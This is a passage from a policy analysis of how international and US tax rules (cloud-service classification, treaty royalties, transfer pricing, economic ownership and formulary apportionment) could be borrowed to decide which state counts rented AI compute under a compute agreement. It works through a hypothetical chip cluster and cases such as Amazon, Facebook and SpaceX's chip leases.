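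Under the final rule, a cloud arrangement can be a service even if the servers are dedicated to one customer and located in that customer's building. The Federal Register gives an example of this, which counts as a service because the provider owns and operates the servers and the customer reaches them through the provider's network. The rule would not apply if the provider only handed over a server for the customer to use.

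In the example cluster, this means that two payments for the same chips are classified differently. The provider operates the chips it hires from the company in L, so the $800 million it pays is probably rent. The developer uses those chips through the provider's network, so its payment is a service fee. If the developer took over a hall and ran the machines itself, its payment would probably be rent too.

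An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send queries to an AI model and receive answers. The final rule has no example of this, but it classifies two similar examples as services: office software that runs on the seller's servers, and a database whose main attraction is the seller's own search engine. A customer who can also download a few files is still buying a service if online access is the main benefit.

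Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that customers can run it on their own machines. Downloading the weights this way is not a cloud transaction, because the definition excludes downloads for use on the customer's device. Commenters had objected to the same distinction for films, arguing that streaming and temporary downloads give the viewer the same thing. The Treasury replied that a download shifts the work of hosting to the customer. This shift matters much more for compute than for films, because a customer who downloads the weights runs the model on its own chips, while an API customer uses someone else's.

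The rule can also treat each sale in a chain as a cloud service, even when all the services run on the same machines. In another of the Federal Register's examples, a streaming company buys capacity from a data-centre operator and sells films to viewers, and both sales are cloud services. An AI developer that rents a cluster and sells access to its model is in the same position as the streaming company. If a compute agreement required every seller of a cloud service to report the capacity behind it, the cluster's provider and the developer would both report the same chip-hours.

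### Equipment royalties and the Indian cases

Other countries need not accept the American classification, and many treaties give them a reason to prefer a different one. The UN Model counts payments for the use of industrial, commercial or scientific equipment as royalties, which the source state may tax up to a rate that the two countries negotiate. The OECD removed the same words from its own Model in 1992, so that Model treats equipment rent as ordinary business profit and applies the permanent establishment test.

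This could greatly increase H's tax revenue. Under the UN Model, a royalty arises in the state where the payer is resident, unless a permanent establishment in another state bears the cost, in which case it arises there. The provider's permanent establishment in H bears the $800 million rent. If H and L had a treaty based on the UN Model with a 10% rate on royalties, H could collect $80 million a year from the leasing company, compared with $1 million in the earlier calculation for the provider's permanent establishment.

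The same clause would help D if the developer's own payment counted as an equipment royalty. The royalty would arise in D because the developer is resident there, even though none of the chips has ever been in the country. Calling a payment rent therefore does not settle which state may tax it, because American source rules depend on where the customer uses the machines, while the UN Model's rule depends first on where the payer is resident.

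India's tax authority has tried this argument against Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider. India's treaty with the United States counts payments for the use of equipment as royalties, and the authority claimed that Indian customers' payments for cloud services were royalties or fees for technical services. A tax tribunal in Delhi rejected the claim in 2023, and the Delhi High Court upheld that decision in 2025. The judges did not regard customers' access to standard, automated services as a right to use Amazon's equipment. A tribunal in Pune had reached the same conclusion in 2018 about EPRSS Prepaid Recharge Services, an Indian company that paid Amazon for web services.

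These decisions agree with the American classification, but they concern ordinary cloud services. A customer that reserved and operated an entire cluster would have a weaker case that it was buying a service rather than leasing equipment. Governments can also write treaties that make this distinction matter less. In 2021 the UN added an article to its model tax treaty that allows the customer's state to tax payments for automated digital services, including cloud computing, without classifying them as royalties.

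### Where a provider performs a cloud service

The United States usually determines where a service is performed by counting the days worked in each place. The New York State Bar Association gives an example from the existing regulations in which an employee earns $80,000 for 300 days of work, 180 of them in the United States, so $48,000 is US-source income. Counting days works for a person but not for software that answers customers on several continents at once.

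Lawyers have often turned instead to a case about Piedras Negras Broadcasting Company, a Mexican radio broadcaster with its principal office just across the Rio Grande from Eagle Pass, Texas. Most of its listeners were in the United States, and American advertisers supplied 95% of its advertising income, but its staff and equipment were in Mexico. In 1942 a federal appeals court held that the source of the income was the act of transmission, so none of it came from the United States. The IRS had formally disagreed when a lower court reached the same result in 1941.

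Eight decades later the IRS adopted the reasoning. The IRS's *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions* (2025), a proposal that it published on the same day as the final rule on classification, would ignore the location of customers and users because it shows only where they consume the service. The proposal would also ignore where the parties sign the contract. It would use a formula based on the provider's costs:

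US share = (US intangible costs + US personnel costs + US tangible costs) / (the same three costs worldwide)

Intangible costs stand in for the value of software and other intellectual property. They consist of the year's research spending on the same line of products, plus royalties and the yearly write-off of any intellectual property bought and used directly in the service. Because software has no obvious location, the proposal would place it where the company's research staff work. If half of the company's research salaries are for work in the United States, half of all its intangible costs would count as American, including royalties and payments to outside researchers. The IRS argues that these employees create the software or manage those who do, and that companies know where their own staff are.

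Personnel costs are the pay of employees whose main job is to provide the service directly, such as engineers, support staff and their immediate managers. Executives, lawyers, accountants and sales staff do not count. The method for attributing profit to a server is almost the reverse, because it gives more weight to the people who make decisions.

Tangible costs are a year's rent or depreciation on the equipment the company uses to provide the service, and they are assigned to the place where the equipment is.

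With P as the United States, the example cluster gives the following result:

| Provider's yearly costs ($ million) | P | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intangible (research) | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Personnel (operations) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Tangible (chip rent) | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 450 | 850 | 1,300 |

P's share is 450/1,300, or about 35%, and the other 65% has a foreign source. The formula only separates American income from foreign income, but all the foreign costs are in H, so the 65% can be called H's share, and nothing goes to L or D. The result would be the same if the provider bought the chips instead of leasing them, because tax law spreads the cost of computers over five years for this purpose, and a fifth of $4 billion is again $800 million. The formula therefore depends much less on legal title than the rules on permanent establishments did.

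The drafters may not have had AI clusters in mind. The IRS explains that intangible property is becoming more important as cloud services need fewer people and less equipment. In its worked example, equipment accounts for $140 of $900 in costs, or 16%, and the United States gets 40% of the income. But in the example cluster, equipment accounts for 62% of the costs.

Using one year's research spending to measure software is also questionable. If the provider stopped its research for a year and kept selling the same service, P's share would fall to 50/900, or about 6%. If it doubled its research in P, P's share would rise to 850/1,700, or 50%. The New York State Bar Association supports the general approach but would average the costs over several years. It would also add electricity to the tangible costs, consider giving intangible property more weight, and locate research costs other than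 salaries separately.

The association's most interesting suggestion is to ignore equipment altogether when the research and personnel costs are either all in the United States or all outside it. Its reason is that a server without staff might not be a permanent establishment under the OECD's rules, yet under the formula it would give the income a source in the place where it stands. The change would prevent a server alone from attracting income, but it would also make the allocation change abruptly in some cases. If the provider moved its $50 million of operations payroll from H to P and left every chip in H, P's share would rise from 35% to 38% under the original formula, but to 100% under the association's version.

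### One company or the whole group

The formula includes only the costs of the company that receives the customer's payment. Suppose the group sets up a new company that leases the chips from L and signs the contract with the developer. The new company has no staff and pays the provider in P a fee to run the service. This fee is not an intangible, personnel or tangible cost, so the only cost left in the formula is $800 million of chip rent in H. P's share is then 0/800 and H's is 100%, although no chips or employees have moved.

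P could still tax the provider's fee, and transfer pricing rules would require that fee to be fair. The IRS relied on this when it chose to look at one legal entity at a time. But the fee might be small. In *Miller v. Commissioner*, a 1997 case described by the New York State Bar Association, a foreign company took on research contracts and passed much of the work to its American subsidiary for cost plus 5%. The Tax Court held that the foreign company's income had no US source, because the company itself performed no work in the United States. At cost plus 5%, the provider in P would earn $25 million on its $500 million payroll, and the rest of the profit on the cluster would belong to other companies in the group.

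Almost all the companies and advisers that commented on this question wanted the IRS to look at each entity separately. One disagreed, warning that American affiliates often develop and maintain the software while a foreign affiliate signs the contracts and records the income. The association gives an example of this structure. A foreign subsidiary earns $1,000 from a cloud customer and pays its American parent $80 to use the parent's software. The formula assigns all the subsidiary's intangible costs to the place where its own researchers work. It employs only a few, all abroad, so the royalty counts as foreign and the US share is zero. If parent and subsidiary counted as one company, the parent's $40 of American research salaries would replace the royalty, and the US share would be 50%.

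The association still prefers to treat companies as separate entities, except in groups that file a single US tax return, partly to avoid double counting. In another example, an American company earns $100 from a cloud service and pays $40 to an American affiliate that supplies the staff. The affiliate already pays US tax on its $40. Treating the two as one company would raise the US share of the first company's income from 75% to 86%, because the calculation would also include the affiliate's payroll.

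Another reason is that combining companies can create conflicts where none existed. The association imagines a foreign parent and its American subsidiary, each serving customers in its own country with its own staff and servers. They split the research equally. If they counted as one company, 37.5% of the parent's income from its home customers would have a US source, and its home country would presumably still tax all of that income.

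These objections are reasonable when the purpose is to tax income, since every company in the group files accounts and pays tax somewhere. They are weaker when the purpose is to count compute. If a whole cluster moves from one national total to another because a different company signed, no later deduction or fee corrects the count. Combining the companies would bring P's share in the example back to 35%, whichever of them signed.

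Thomson Reuters' *IRS makes a move on cloud transaction sourcing rule* reports that two industry groups, the Software Coalition and the Information Technology Industry Council, have called for the proposal's withdrawal. The Software Coalition considers the formula too rigid, and would rather hold off on rules for services that AI provides on its own until people understand AI models better. The IRS's *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions; Hearing* (2025) announced a public hearing in June 2025. In May 2026 The Tax Adviser still described the sourcing rules as proposed, so the IRS had apparently neither finalised nor withdrawn them by then. The classification of cloud transactions as services is final whatever happens to the sourcing rules.

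### Who would count rented compute

A lease gives the customer the use of particular machines for a time, so if rented compute is a lease, it would be natural to count it towards the renter's state. In a service, the provider keeps the machines and sells what they do, so the compute would stay in the provider's total. Applying the American labels in this way gives:

| Arrangement | US label since 2025 | State that would count the compute |
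|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines on shared servers | Service | Provider's (P) |
| Whole cluster reserved for the developer, run by the provider | Service | Provider's (P) |
| Whole cluster reserved for the developer, run by the developer | Probably a lease | Renter's (D) |
| API access to the developer's model | Service | Developer's (D) or its cloud provider's (P), not the API customer's |

The problem is that the developer can train the same model in the second and third rows, but D's total includes the whole cluster in one and none of it in the other. The result depends on who operates the machines and how the developer accesses them, and the parties can arrange both to suit the rule. A developer in a state close to its cap would ask the provider to keep running the cluster, as most developers probably would anyway. A rule that classifies nearly all rented compute as a service would therefore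 leave the renter's state with almost no rented compute to report.

An agreement could also borrow the source rules. Compute would then be assigned to H if the transaction were a lease, and split 35% to P and 65% to H if it were a service. This would be a mistake for counting chips. Research and payroll help to explain where a provider earns its income, but they are a poor guide to how much computing is going on. Doubling the research budget in P would raise P's share of the cluster to 50% without increasing the cluster's output. If the drafters removed those costs from the formula, only the equipment would remain, and the rule would count the cluster by site.

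Recording chip-hours by customer, regardless of how the contract is labelled, would be simpler. The provider needs these records for billing, and they would show that the developer in D used the whole cluster even though its payment was a service fee. The agreement would still need a rule for determining where a customer is located.

The final US regulations contain one possible rule, for software that customers buy and download. Under the old rule, the sale took place wherever ownership passed to the buyer, and the Federal Register explains that sellers could choose that place in the contract with no other practical effect. The Treasury first proposed using the place of download, but companies objected that privacy laws can prevent them from collecting that location and that virtual private networks can disguise it. The final rule uses the buyer's billing address, except for sales arranged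 to avoid tax, such as by renting a post office box abroad.

A billing address would be easy for cloud providers to report, but it would not always identify the state whose developer is using the chips. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foreign affiliate buys software for other companies in its group. The Treasury accepts the affiliate's address because it regularly buys for the group. In another example, an affiliate that does not normally buy for the group makes the purchase to avoid tax, so the Treasury looks instead to the company that negotiated the purchase and will use the software. If a compute agreement made the same exception for regular buyers, a developer in D could set up a genuine purchasing office in another country and have it rent clusters for the whole group, and all of that compute would count towards the other country. To prevent this, the rule would have to attribute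 chip-hours to the company that runs the workload, even when the company that pays is a genuine purchaser.

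## Legal and economic ownership inside a multinational group

The leasing company in L and the provider in P belong to one group, so nobody bargained over the $800 million rent between them. Tax authorities can challenge such arrangements in two main ways. They can apply the arm's length test, the core of transfer pricing, to the rent. Since 2015 they have also examined economic ownership more closely, asking which company controls an asset's risks and should therefore receive the returns, regardless of who holds legal title.

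### The arm's length method, step by step

Under the OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022), a tax examiner first establishes what the companies' dealing actually is. The examiner starts with the written lease, but the companies' conduct prevails if it differs. If the lease states that the company in L selects the chips, the examiner will want to know who actually negotiated with the chip maker and whether anyone in L could have turned the purchase down.

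The examiner then lists what each company does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears. Risk has its own six-step procedure, which International Tax Review's *TP controversy perspective* treats as the starting point for describing any dealing within a group. The examiner identifies the risks that matter (for chips, mainly that they lose value quickly or that nobody rents them) and reads the contract to see who assumes each one. The examiner finds out who makes the decisions about each risk and who could afford the loss, then checks whether the contract matches these facts. If it doesn't, the examiner reassigns the risk to the company that controls it and can afford it. The last step is to price the dealing.

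The most direct method is to find the rent that an unrelated lessor charges for similar chips. If no such lease exists, the examiner can take the company with the simpler role and assign it the mark-up or profit margin that independent companies earn for similar work. If both companies contribute something unusual, the examiner can split their combined profit. Whatever the method, the examiner has to adjust for differences between the group's deal and the independent deal used for comparison, such as the length of the lease or a guarantee from the parent company. The result is usually a range of acceptable prices, so the group has some choice over which price to use.

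### Two rents for the same chips

Suppose the developer pays the provider $1.6 billion a year. The provider's payroll is still $500 million, and the leasing company's yearly depreciation on the chips is $800 million. Ignoring power, interest and the small profit taxable in H, the group's accounts at two different rents would be:

| Yearly profit ($ million) | Rent of $800 million | Rent of $1,000 million |
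|---|---|---|
| Provider in P (revenue less payroll and rent) | 300 | 100 |
| Leasing company in L (rent less depreciation) | 0 | 200 |
| Group | 300 | 300 |

The higher rent moves $200 million of profit from P to L every year. If P taxes profit at 20% and L doesn't tax it, the group saves $40 million a year in tax. All the chips stay in H, and the developer would not notice the change.

The authorities in P would prefer the lower rent but would struggle to defend it. At $800 million a year, the lessor would take five years to recover its $4 billion, and would earn nothing for interest or risk unless it could sell the old chips. A lessor that wanted 8% a year and expected the chips to be worthless after five years would charge about $1,000 million a year. If the examiner found that independent lessors earn between 5% and 9%, any rent from about $924 million to $1,028 million would pass the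 arm's length test. Most of the shift in profit can therefore pass the test, as long as the examiner accepts that the company in L is a genuine lessor.

### From title to control of risk

Whether a group company is a genuine lessor began to matter more in 2015. An OECD Council legal text acknowledges that companies could misapply the older transfer pricing rules so that profit ended up away from the activity that produced it. A group could give money and legal title to a company with almost no staff, assign it the risks by contract, and pay it accordingly.

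Actions 8 to 10 of the BEPS project were meant to stop this. The final report, the OECD's *Aligning Transfer Pricing Outcomes with Value Creation, Actions 8-10* (2015), covers intangible assets, contracts that assign risk to companies that do little to manage it, and capital-rich group members, which the OECD calls "cash boxes". A cash box that provides funding but does not control the financial risks is entitled to no more than a risk-free return, and to less if the deal makes no commercial sense. A company that does control those risks can earn a risk-adjusted return. According to Kroll's *The OECD Releases a 2022 Update to Its Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022), the 2022 edition of the guidelines explains this distinction more clearly.

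Suppose the leasing company, L, has two directors, who sign whatever P sends them, and the risk-free rate is 4%. The rent that gives L a 4% return on the chips is about $899 million, so roughly $100 million a year of profit goes back from L to P. L still keeps about $99 million a year for having supplied the money. It also still holds title to the chips, but the new rule cuts its reward for doing so roughly in half.

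The guidance lists five functions for intangible assets such as patents and software: development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation. A company that owns a patent but performs and controls none of these functions is entitled to none of the patent's profit beyond a return on any funding it provided. If the provider's group transferred its cluster-management software to L but kept the $400 million research programme in P, most of the return on the software would belong in P.

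Control of risk requires people with the skill and authority to make decisions, but only a few, and they are much easier to move than a data centre. The leasing company could hire ten experienced managers who really did decide which chips to buy, how long to lease them for and when to sell. It would then have a good claim to the full 8%. If the managers cost $5 million a year, the group would have protected about $100 million of profit in L.

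### Amazon and Facebook in court

Two American disputes show how long such questions can take to resolve. Both concern cost sharing, in which affiliates split the cost of developing technology and each receives the right to exploit it in its own territory. An affiliate that joins must also pay for existing technology. The courts applied US regulations rather than the OECD's 2015 guidance, but they faced the same problem of pricing something that independent companies rarely sell.

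In 2005 Amazon made a Luxembourg company the holding company and headquarters of its European business. Amazon set the company's payment for existing intangibles at $254.5 million, assuming they would last seven years (Mondaq, *Amazon Prevails in Ninth Circuit*). The IRS put the figure at $3.6 billion after valuing the European business by its expected cash flow, which included the value of things like goodwill and an experienced workforce (EY, 2019). The extra tax at issue was $234 million (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Wrongly Calculated Value of Amazon's Pre-Existing Intangibles By Including Residual-Business Assets*, 2019).

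The US Tax Court called the IRS figure arbitrary in 2017. It used prices from comparable dealings between independent companies, as Amazon had, but corrected Amazon's calculations. The corrected payment was about $779 million, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Amazon's Cost Sharing Valuation*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in *Amazon.com Inc. et al. v. Commissioner* (2019) because the 1990s regulations did not cover the wider business assets. But according to Tax Notes, a specialist publication, the court said in its first footnote that the government would have won under the 2009 regulations or the 2017 tax law.

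The US Tax Court case *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) was the first to test those 2009 regulations. Under a September 2010 arrangement, Facebook's American parent kept the rights to the platform in the United States and Canada, and an Irish subsidiary received the rights for the rest of the world. The IRS calculated the subsidiary's price of joining the arrangement with the income method, which estimates what the subsidiary would earn under cost sharing and subtracts what it would earn from its best realistic alternative, such as licensing the technology.

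Facebook argued that the method didn't fit because both companies had contributed something valuable. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Navigating Transfer Pricing in Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner* lists three inputs that Facebook also disputed: the revenue forecast, the discount rate and the best alternative. The court accepted the method but rejected important parts of the IRS calculation. Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins* reports that the valuation fell from $19.9 billion to $7.8 billion.

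| | Amazon | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Company's valuation | $255 million | $6.3 billion |
| IRS valuation | $3.6 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Court's valuation | About $779 million | $7.8 billion |
| Start of the arrangement | 2005 | 2010 |
| Decision | 2017, upheld in 2019 | 2025 |

Commentators disagreed about who won the second case. Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* emphasises the method, but Facebook did much better on the amount. The court's figure was only 11% of the way from Facebook's to the IRS's, compared with 16% of the way from Amazon's in the Amazon case. Each dispute lasted about 14 years from the start of the arrangement, and Bloomberg Government noted that a second Facebook petition, covering two more tax years, was still open. At that pace, the chips in the example cluster would be worn out or obsolete long before a court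 decided who their economic owner was.

### Estimates of how much profit moves

*The Missing Profits of Nations*, by Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, contains the best-known estimate of profit shifting. They compared profits with wages in foreign-owned and locally owned firms. In tax havens, the foreign-owned firms made far more profit per dollar of wages than the local ones, and the economists treated the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere. They estimated that multinationals moved 36% of the profit they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015, or more than $600 billion. Wier and Zucman later estimated 37% for 2019, close to $1 trillion, and put the loss at about 10% of the world's corporate tax revenue. In 2015 the OECD had estimated the loss at 4% to 10%.

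One criticism is that high profits per worker are not always a sign of profit shifting. A factory with expensive machines, or a subsidiary that really does own and manage valuable technology, will also have high profits relative to its wages. Another criticism, from the economists Blouin and Robinson, is that US data on foreign subsidiaries can count the same profit twice, once in the company that earns it and again in its holding company. This is a bigger problem for studies that rely directly on those data than for the three economists, who start from national accounts, where operating profit excludes dividends from subsidiaries. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but even the OECD's lower figure implies that companies shift a large amount of profit.

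A count of chips by owner could contain the same duplication if a holding company and its subsidiary both reported the subsidiary's hardware.

### Ireland's 26% growth

Ireland's national accounts show how much an official total can change when assets change hands on paper. On July 12, 2016, the Irish statistics office announced that the economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015, or by 32.4% before adjusting for inflation. The economist Paul Krugman called this "leprechaun economics". The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) attributes the growth mainly to a few large multinationals that had relocated intellectual property to Ireland, attracted partly by low corporation tax. The sales generated by that property then counted as Irish production. eolas Magazine reports that the relocations, some of them of entire corporate balance sheets, added about €300 billion to the country's capital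 stock. Khder et al. found no similar increase in employment or new physical capital.

The usual remedy for a country with many foreign companies is to use gross national income (GNI) instead of gross domestic product (GDP), because GNI leaves out profit that belongs to foreign owners. This did not fully correct Ireland's figures. If an Irish subsidiary earns €10 billion from relocated patents, writes off €6 billion of their value and makes a €4 billion profit for its American parent, GDP rises by €10 billion. GNI subtracts only the profit, so it still rises by €6 billion, although almost nobody in Ireland is better off.

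In September 2016, the statistics office convened a review group chaired by Philip Lane, who described it to a parliamentary committee in *Opening statement by Governor Philip R. Lane* (Lane, 2017). The group proposed a new measure, modified GNI, usually written GNI*. According to a record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2017), GNI* also excludes the depreciation of relocated assets and the effect of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland on paper. In the example, GNI* would not rise. The measure makes the same correction for aircraft owned by leasing companies in Ireland, many of which fly for airlines in other countries. Those aircraft are probably the closest thing in national accounts to chips that are owned in L and run in H.

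*CSO acknowledges problems with headline indicators*, in The Irish Times, puts GNI* for 2016 at €189 billion and GDP at €276 billion, so the new measure made the economy look about a third smaller. The two measures still diverged in 2025, when GDP grew by 8%, after a first estimate of 12.3%, and GNI* grew by 4.7%, according to McNamara, in *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance*. The Central Statistics Office (2026) estimated that GDP fell by 7.0% in the first quarter of 2026, while a measure of domestic demand rose by 0.3%.

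Legal title is only part of the problem, because the international standards for national accounts already assign assets to their economic owner. But statisticians have to work from company accounts, and the Irish subsidiaries' accounts showed the intellectual property as theirs. Khder et al. conclude that the standards need a clearer concept of economic ownership and a practical way to apply it. A compute agreement that used the same term without saying how to test it could have the same result. L's total would jump when the group transferred the chips to its leasing company, and L might then publish a modified total to show that it had no chips. That correction would help readers in L, but the other members still would not know where to count the chips.

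### AI chips in a financing vehicle

Companies outside the operator's group can also own chips, including financing vehicles, which investors set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. In October 2025 a subsidiary of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, agreed to lease AI hardware from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Valor's founder is on the SpaceX board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, describes three such leases, with total payments of $6.986 billion, $6.633 billion and $6.587 billion.

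Apollo, an investment company, led the lending for one of the deals, which it announced as a $5.4 billion purchase and lease of equipment that included Nvidia's GB200 chips (Apollo 2026). Nvidia also invested in the Valor fund. According to *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, Apollo's summary of the loan, a new vehicle buys the chips from the manufacturer with $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion of equity, then leases them to SpaceX for five years. The lease is "triple net", which normally means that the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. SpaceX guarantees the payments.

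The vehicle has legal title. Its investors bear some of the economic risk, because their return depends on what the chips are worth when the lease ends, and they could lose money if SpaceX failed to pay. But SpaceX uses the chips and pays most of the costs of keeping them. If the second lease covers the $5.4 billion purchase, as the vehicle's name suggests, SpaceX will pay the full price plus 23% before the investors sell any chips. The same terms would put the rent on the example cluster at about $983 million a year. An examiner looking for a comparable lease might find that useful, but would have to ask whether Valor and SpaceX are independent enough for the comparison to hold.

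SpaceX's accounts also suggest that it is the main economic owner of the equipment and that the vehicle is closer to a lender. The company recorded two of the deals as "failed sale-leasebacks", meaning that under accounting rules it had not sold the equipment. It therefore treated the money it received as a loan, and at the end of March 2026 it had about $9.04 billion of debt from the two deals. It kept the hardware in the first deal on its balance sheet as its own property. Tax law can treat such deals differently from accounting rules.

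Legal and economic ownership do not identify the developer running the chips. The SpaceX filing also discloses that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's two Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If some of that capacity comes from Valor's chips, an investment vehicle owns them, SpaceX bears most of the risk and Anthropic decides what they compute. All three are American, but in the example cluster the entities in these roles are in L, P and D.

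### Control of risk or control of the chips

A test based on control of risk would work better than one based on legal title. If the directors of the company in L only signed papers, the test would assign the chips to P, where the provider decides what to buy and whom to rent to. The group could not change the result just by redrafting the lease.

But a company can deserve a profit under this test without being able to train a model. An insurer that promised to cover any fall in the chips' value would bear an important risk and might manage it expertly, yet it couldn't start a training run. The test would also create a serious loophole. By paying $5 million a year for the ten managers in L, the group could move $4 billion of chips from P's total to L's, while the provider's engineers kept running them as before.

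Physical control is easier to check. Inspectors can find out who has the keys to the building, who can cut the power and who can log in as an administrator. These powers may still be split among several states. The staff in H can switch the cluster off, the provider in P can refuse a customer, and the developer in D chooses the workload. An agreement would have to name the power that counts. The power to admit or stop a workload seems the most useful for identifying the operator, because a group can't transfer it to L without giving someone there real authority over the machines. But a small team can administer a cluster remotely, so this power can also move between states, and it should only supplement a record of the site and the developer.

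The most useful part of transfer pricing to borrow is its order of inquiry, which starts with the contract and then checks it against conduct. A compute agreement could apply this by presuming that a company which only finances or leases out chips is not their operator. The leasing company in L would still have to appear in the register, because it could take the chips back if the provider stopped paying. The chips would count towards another state only when L's company, or a new operator it had chosen, could decide what ran on them.

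## Splitting a group's total by formula: property, payroll and sales

The $800 million rent between the leasing company and the provider matters only because tax law treats them as two taxpayers. Formulary apportionment treats the group as one taxpayer, adds up its profit and divides the total among jurisdictions by a formula. The League of Nations' tax committee accepted this method only as a last resort, but the American states made it their normal method for taxing companies that operate across state lines. The states had already divided the value of railroads in the nineteenth century, often by miles of track, because a stretch of rail is worth little without the rest of the line.

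### From a group's profit to a state's share

Officials first decide which companies belong to the unitary business, a business whose parts depend on or contribute to one another. Common ownership is necessary but not enough. American courts also look for central management, functional integration and economies of scale. In *Container Corporation of America v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court required a flow of value between the parts, though not a flow of goods. The leasing company and the provider would easily qualify, since the provider depends on the leasing company's chips.

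The next step is to combine the companies' profits and cancel out the transactions between them. The rent is a cost to one company and income to the other, so the example group's profit is $300 million a year however much rent is charged.

Each state then taxes a fraction of the total. In the classic formula, the fraction is the average of three ratios:

State's share = 1/3 × (property in the state / all property + payroll in the state / all payroll + sales in the state / all sales)

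A formula can give a very different profit figure from a company's own accounts. Butler Brothers, an Illinois wholesaler, reported a loss of about $83,000 at its San Francisco branch for 1935. California calculated that the branch had about 8% of the company's property, payroll and sales, and taxed it on that share of the national profit, or about $94,000. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1942, partly because the branch gained from the company's bulk buying in ways its separate accounts might not show.

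In 1957 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws for US states, published the Uniform Division of Income for Tax Purposes Act (UDITPA), which gave equal weight to property, payroll and sales. According to ITEP, an American research group on taxation, the drafters wanted the states together to tax a company's profit exactly once. But the commission could only propose the law, and only about half the states with a corporate income tax ever adopted it. North Dakota did so in 1965, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Uniform Division of Income for Tax Purposes Act*.

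The formula applies to business income. *2007 California Revenue and Taxation Code Article 2* (2007), Justia's reprint of California's version of the act, defines this as income from the regular course of a company's trade. The property factor includes land, buildings and equipment but not patents or software, so a group cannot change it by assigning a patent to a subsidiary.

### The example cluster under different weights

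The three factors of the example cluster point to three different states. All $4 billion of chips are in H. Of the $500 million payroll, $450 million is in P and $50 million in H. The only customer is in D. Ignoring offices and other small assets, equal weights give H (100% + 10% + 0%) / 3, or about 37%, and other weights give very different results:

| Formula | H | P | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
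| Equal weights | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Sales counted twice | 27.5% | 22.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Sales only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Payroll only | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Property only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

L gets nothing under any of them, because it has the legal owner but no machines, staff or customers. With equal weights, H could tax $110 million of the $300 million profit, compared with $5 million under the cost-plus calculation for a permanent establishment.

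Ownership still has a small influence, because UDITPA values owned property at its original cost and rented property at eight times the yearly rent. That multiple works for a building whose yearly rent is an eighth of its price. Chips lose value faster, so their rent is higher relative to their price. Suppose a group owns a $4 billion cluster in one state and rents an identical one in another state from an outside company for $800 million a year. The act would value the rented cluster at $6.4 billion, and the state that hosts it would get 62% of the property factor.

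### What the Supreme Court allowed

Iowa's formula counted only sales. Moorman, an Illinois maker of animal feed, made about a fifth of its sales in Iowa. It complained that Iowa was taxing profit that Illinois also taxed under its three-factor formula.

When states use different formulas, together they can tax more or less than a company's whole profit. In a simplified case, a company has all its property and staff in a state that weights property, payroll and sales equally. It makes 80% of its sales there and 20% in a state that counts only sales. The home state taxes (100% + 100% + 80%) / 3, or 93%, of the profit and the other state taxes 20%, for a total of 113%. If the two states swapped formulas, they would tax 80% and 7%, leaving 13% of the profit untaxed.

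In *Moorman Mfg. Co. v. Bair* (1978), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the overlap. The majority reasoned that the Constitution did not prescribe a formula, that Moorman had not shown that Iowa's share was out of proportion to the company's business there, and that Congress was the right body to impose a uniform rule, which it has never done. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that a state's power to tax should depend on commercial activity within the state, not on sales volume.

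The Court limits how states can use such formulas. In 1931 it rejected North Carolina's use of a property-only formula, which assigned the state at least 66% of a leather maker's income when the evidence suggested no more than about 22%.

*Container* involved a paperboard packaging company with headquarters in Illinois and subsidiaries in Latin America and Europe. California included the subsidiaries' profit and factors in its calculation, which raised the company's taxable income in the state by about 14%. The Court saw no constitutional reason to prefer the arm's length method to the formula, since both are imperfect ways of locating profit.

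In 1994 the US Supreme Court extended the ruling to groups with foreign parents, in a case brought by the British bank Barclays. Foreign governments had objected strongly to states combining a multinational's worldwide income, and the United Kingdom had passed a law that allowed it to retaliate. By then California let companies choose a "water's edge" calculation, which leaves out most foreign affiliates, and states had mostly stopped insisting on worldwide combination.

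A compact between the states did not protect the common formula either. The Multistate Tax Compact of 1967 let a company choose UDITPA's equal weights even if a member state normally used different ones. California joined in 1974, but in 1993 it began to count sales twice and withdrew the choice. Gillette and several other companies sued, and in *The Gillette Company v. California Franchise Tax Board*, California's highest court ruled that the legislature could stop companies from relying on the compact. Any compute agreement that used weights would therefore need to explicitly ban members from changing them alone.

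### The move to sales, and profit that no state taxes

Most states that changed their formulas gave more weight to sales. Legislators like this because a company can build a plant and hire people in a state that counts only sales without raising its corporate tax there, as the Tax Foundation's *Important Tax Cases* explains. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Proposed Model Compact Article IV Amendments* (2012) recommended counting sales twice and dividing the sum of the factors by four. In one edition of the Federation of Tax Administrators' *State Apportionment of Corporate Income*, Utah and Wisconsin counted only sales, and Tennessee counted them three times.

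The more weight sales have, the more it matters where a sale takes place. For goods, UDITPA generally uses the place of delivery. For services, it originally assigned the whole sale to the state where the seller incurred most of the cost of performing it. If research counts as a cost, the provider in the example has costs of $850 million in H and $450 million in P, so all $1.6 billion of sales would go to H. Equal weights would then give H 70%, P 30% and D nothing. Unlike the federal cost formula proposed for cloud income, this rule does not split the sale, so the whole amount would move to P if costs there rose above $850 million. Many states have since switched to the customer's location, which puts the provider's sales in D.

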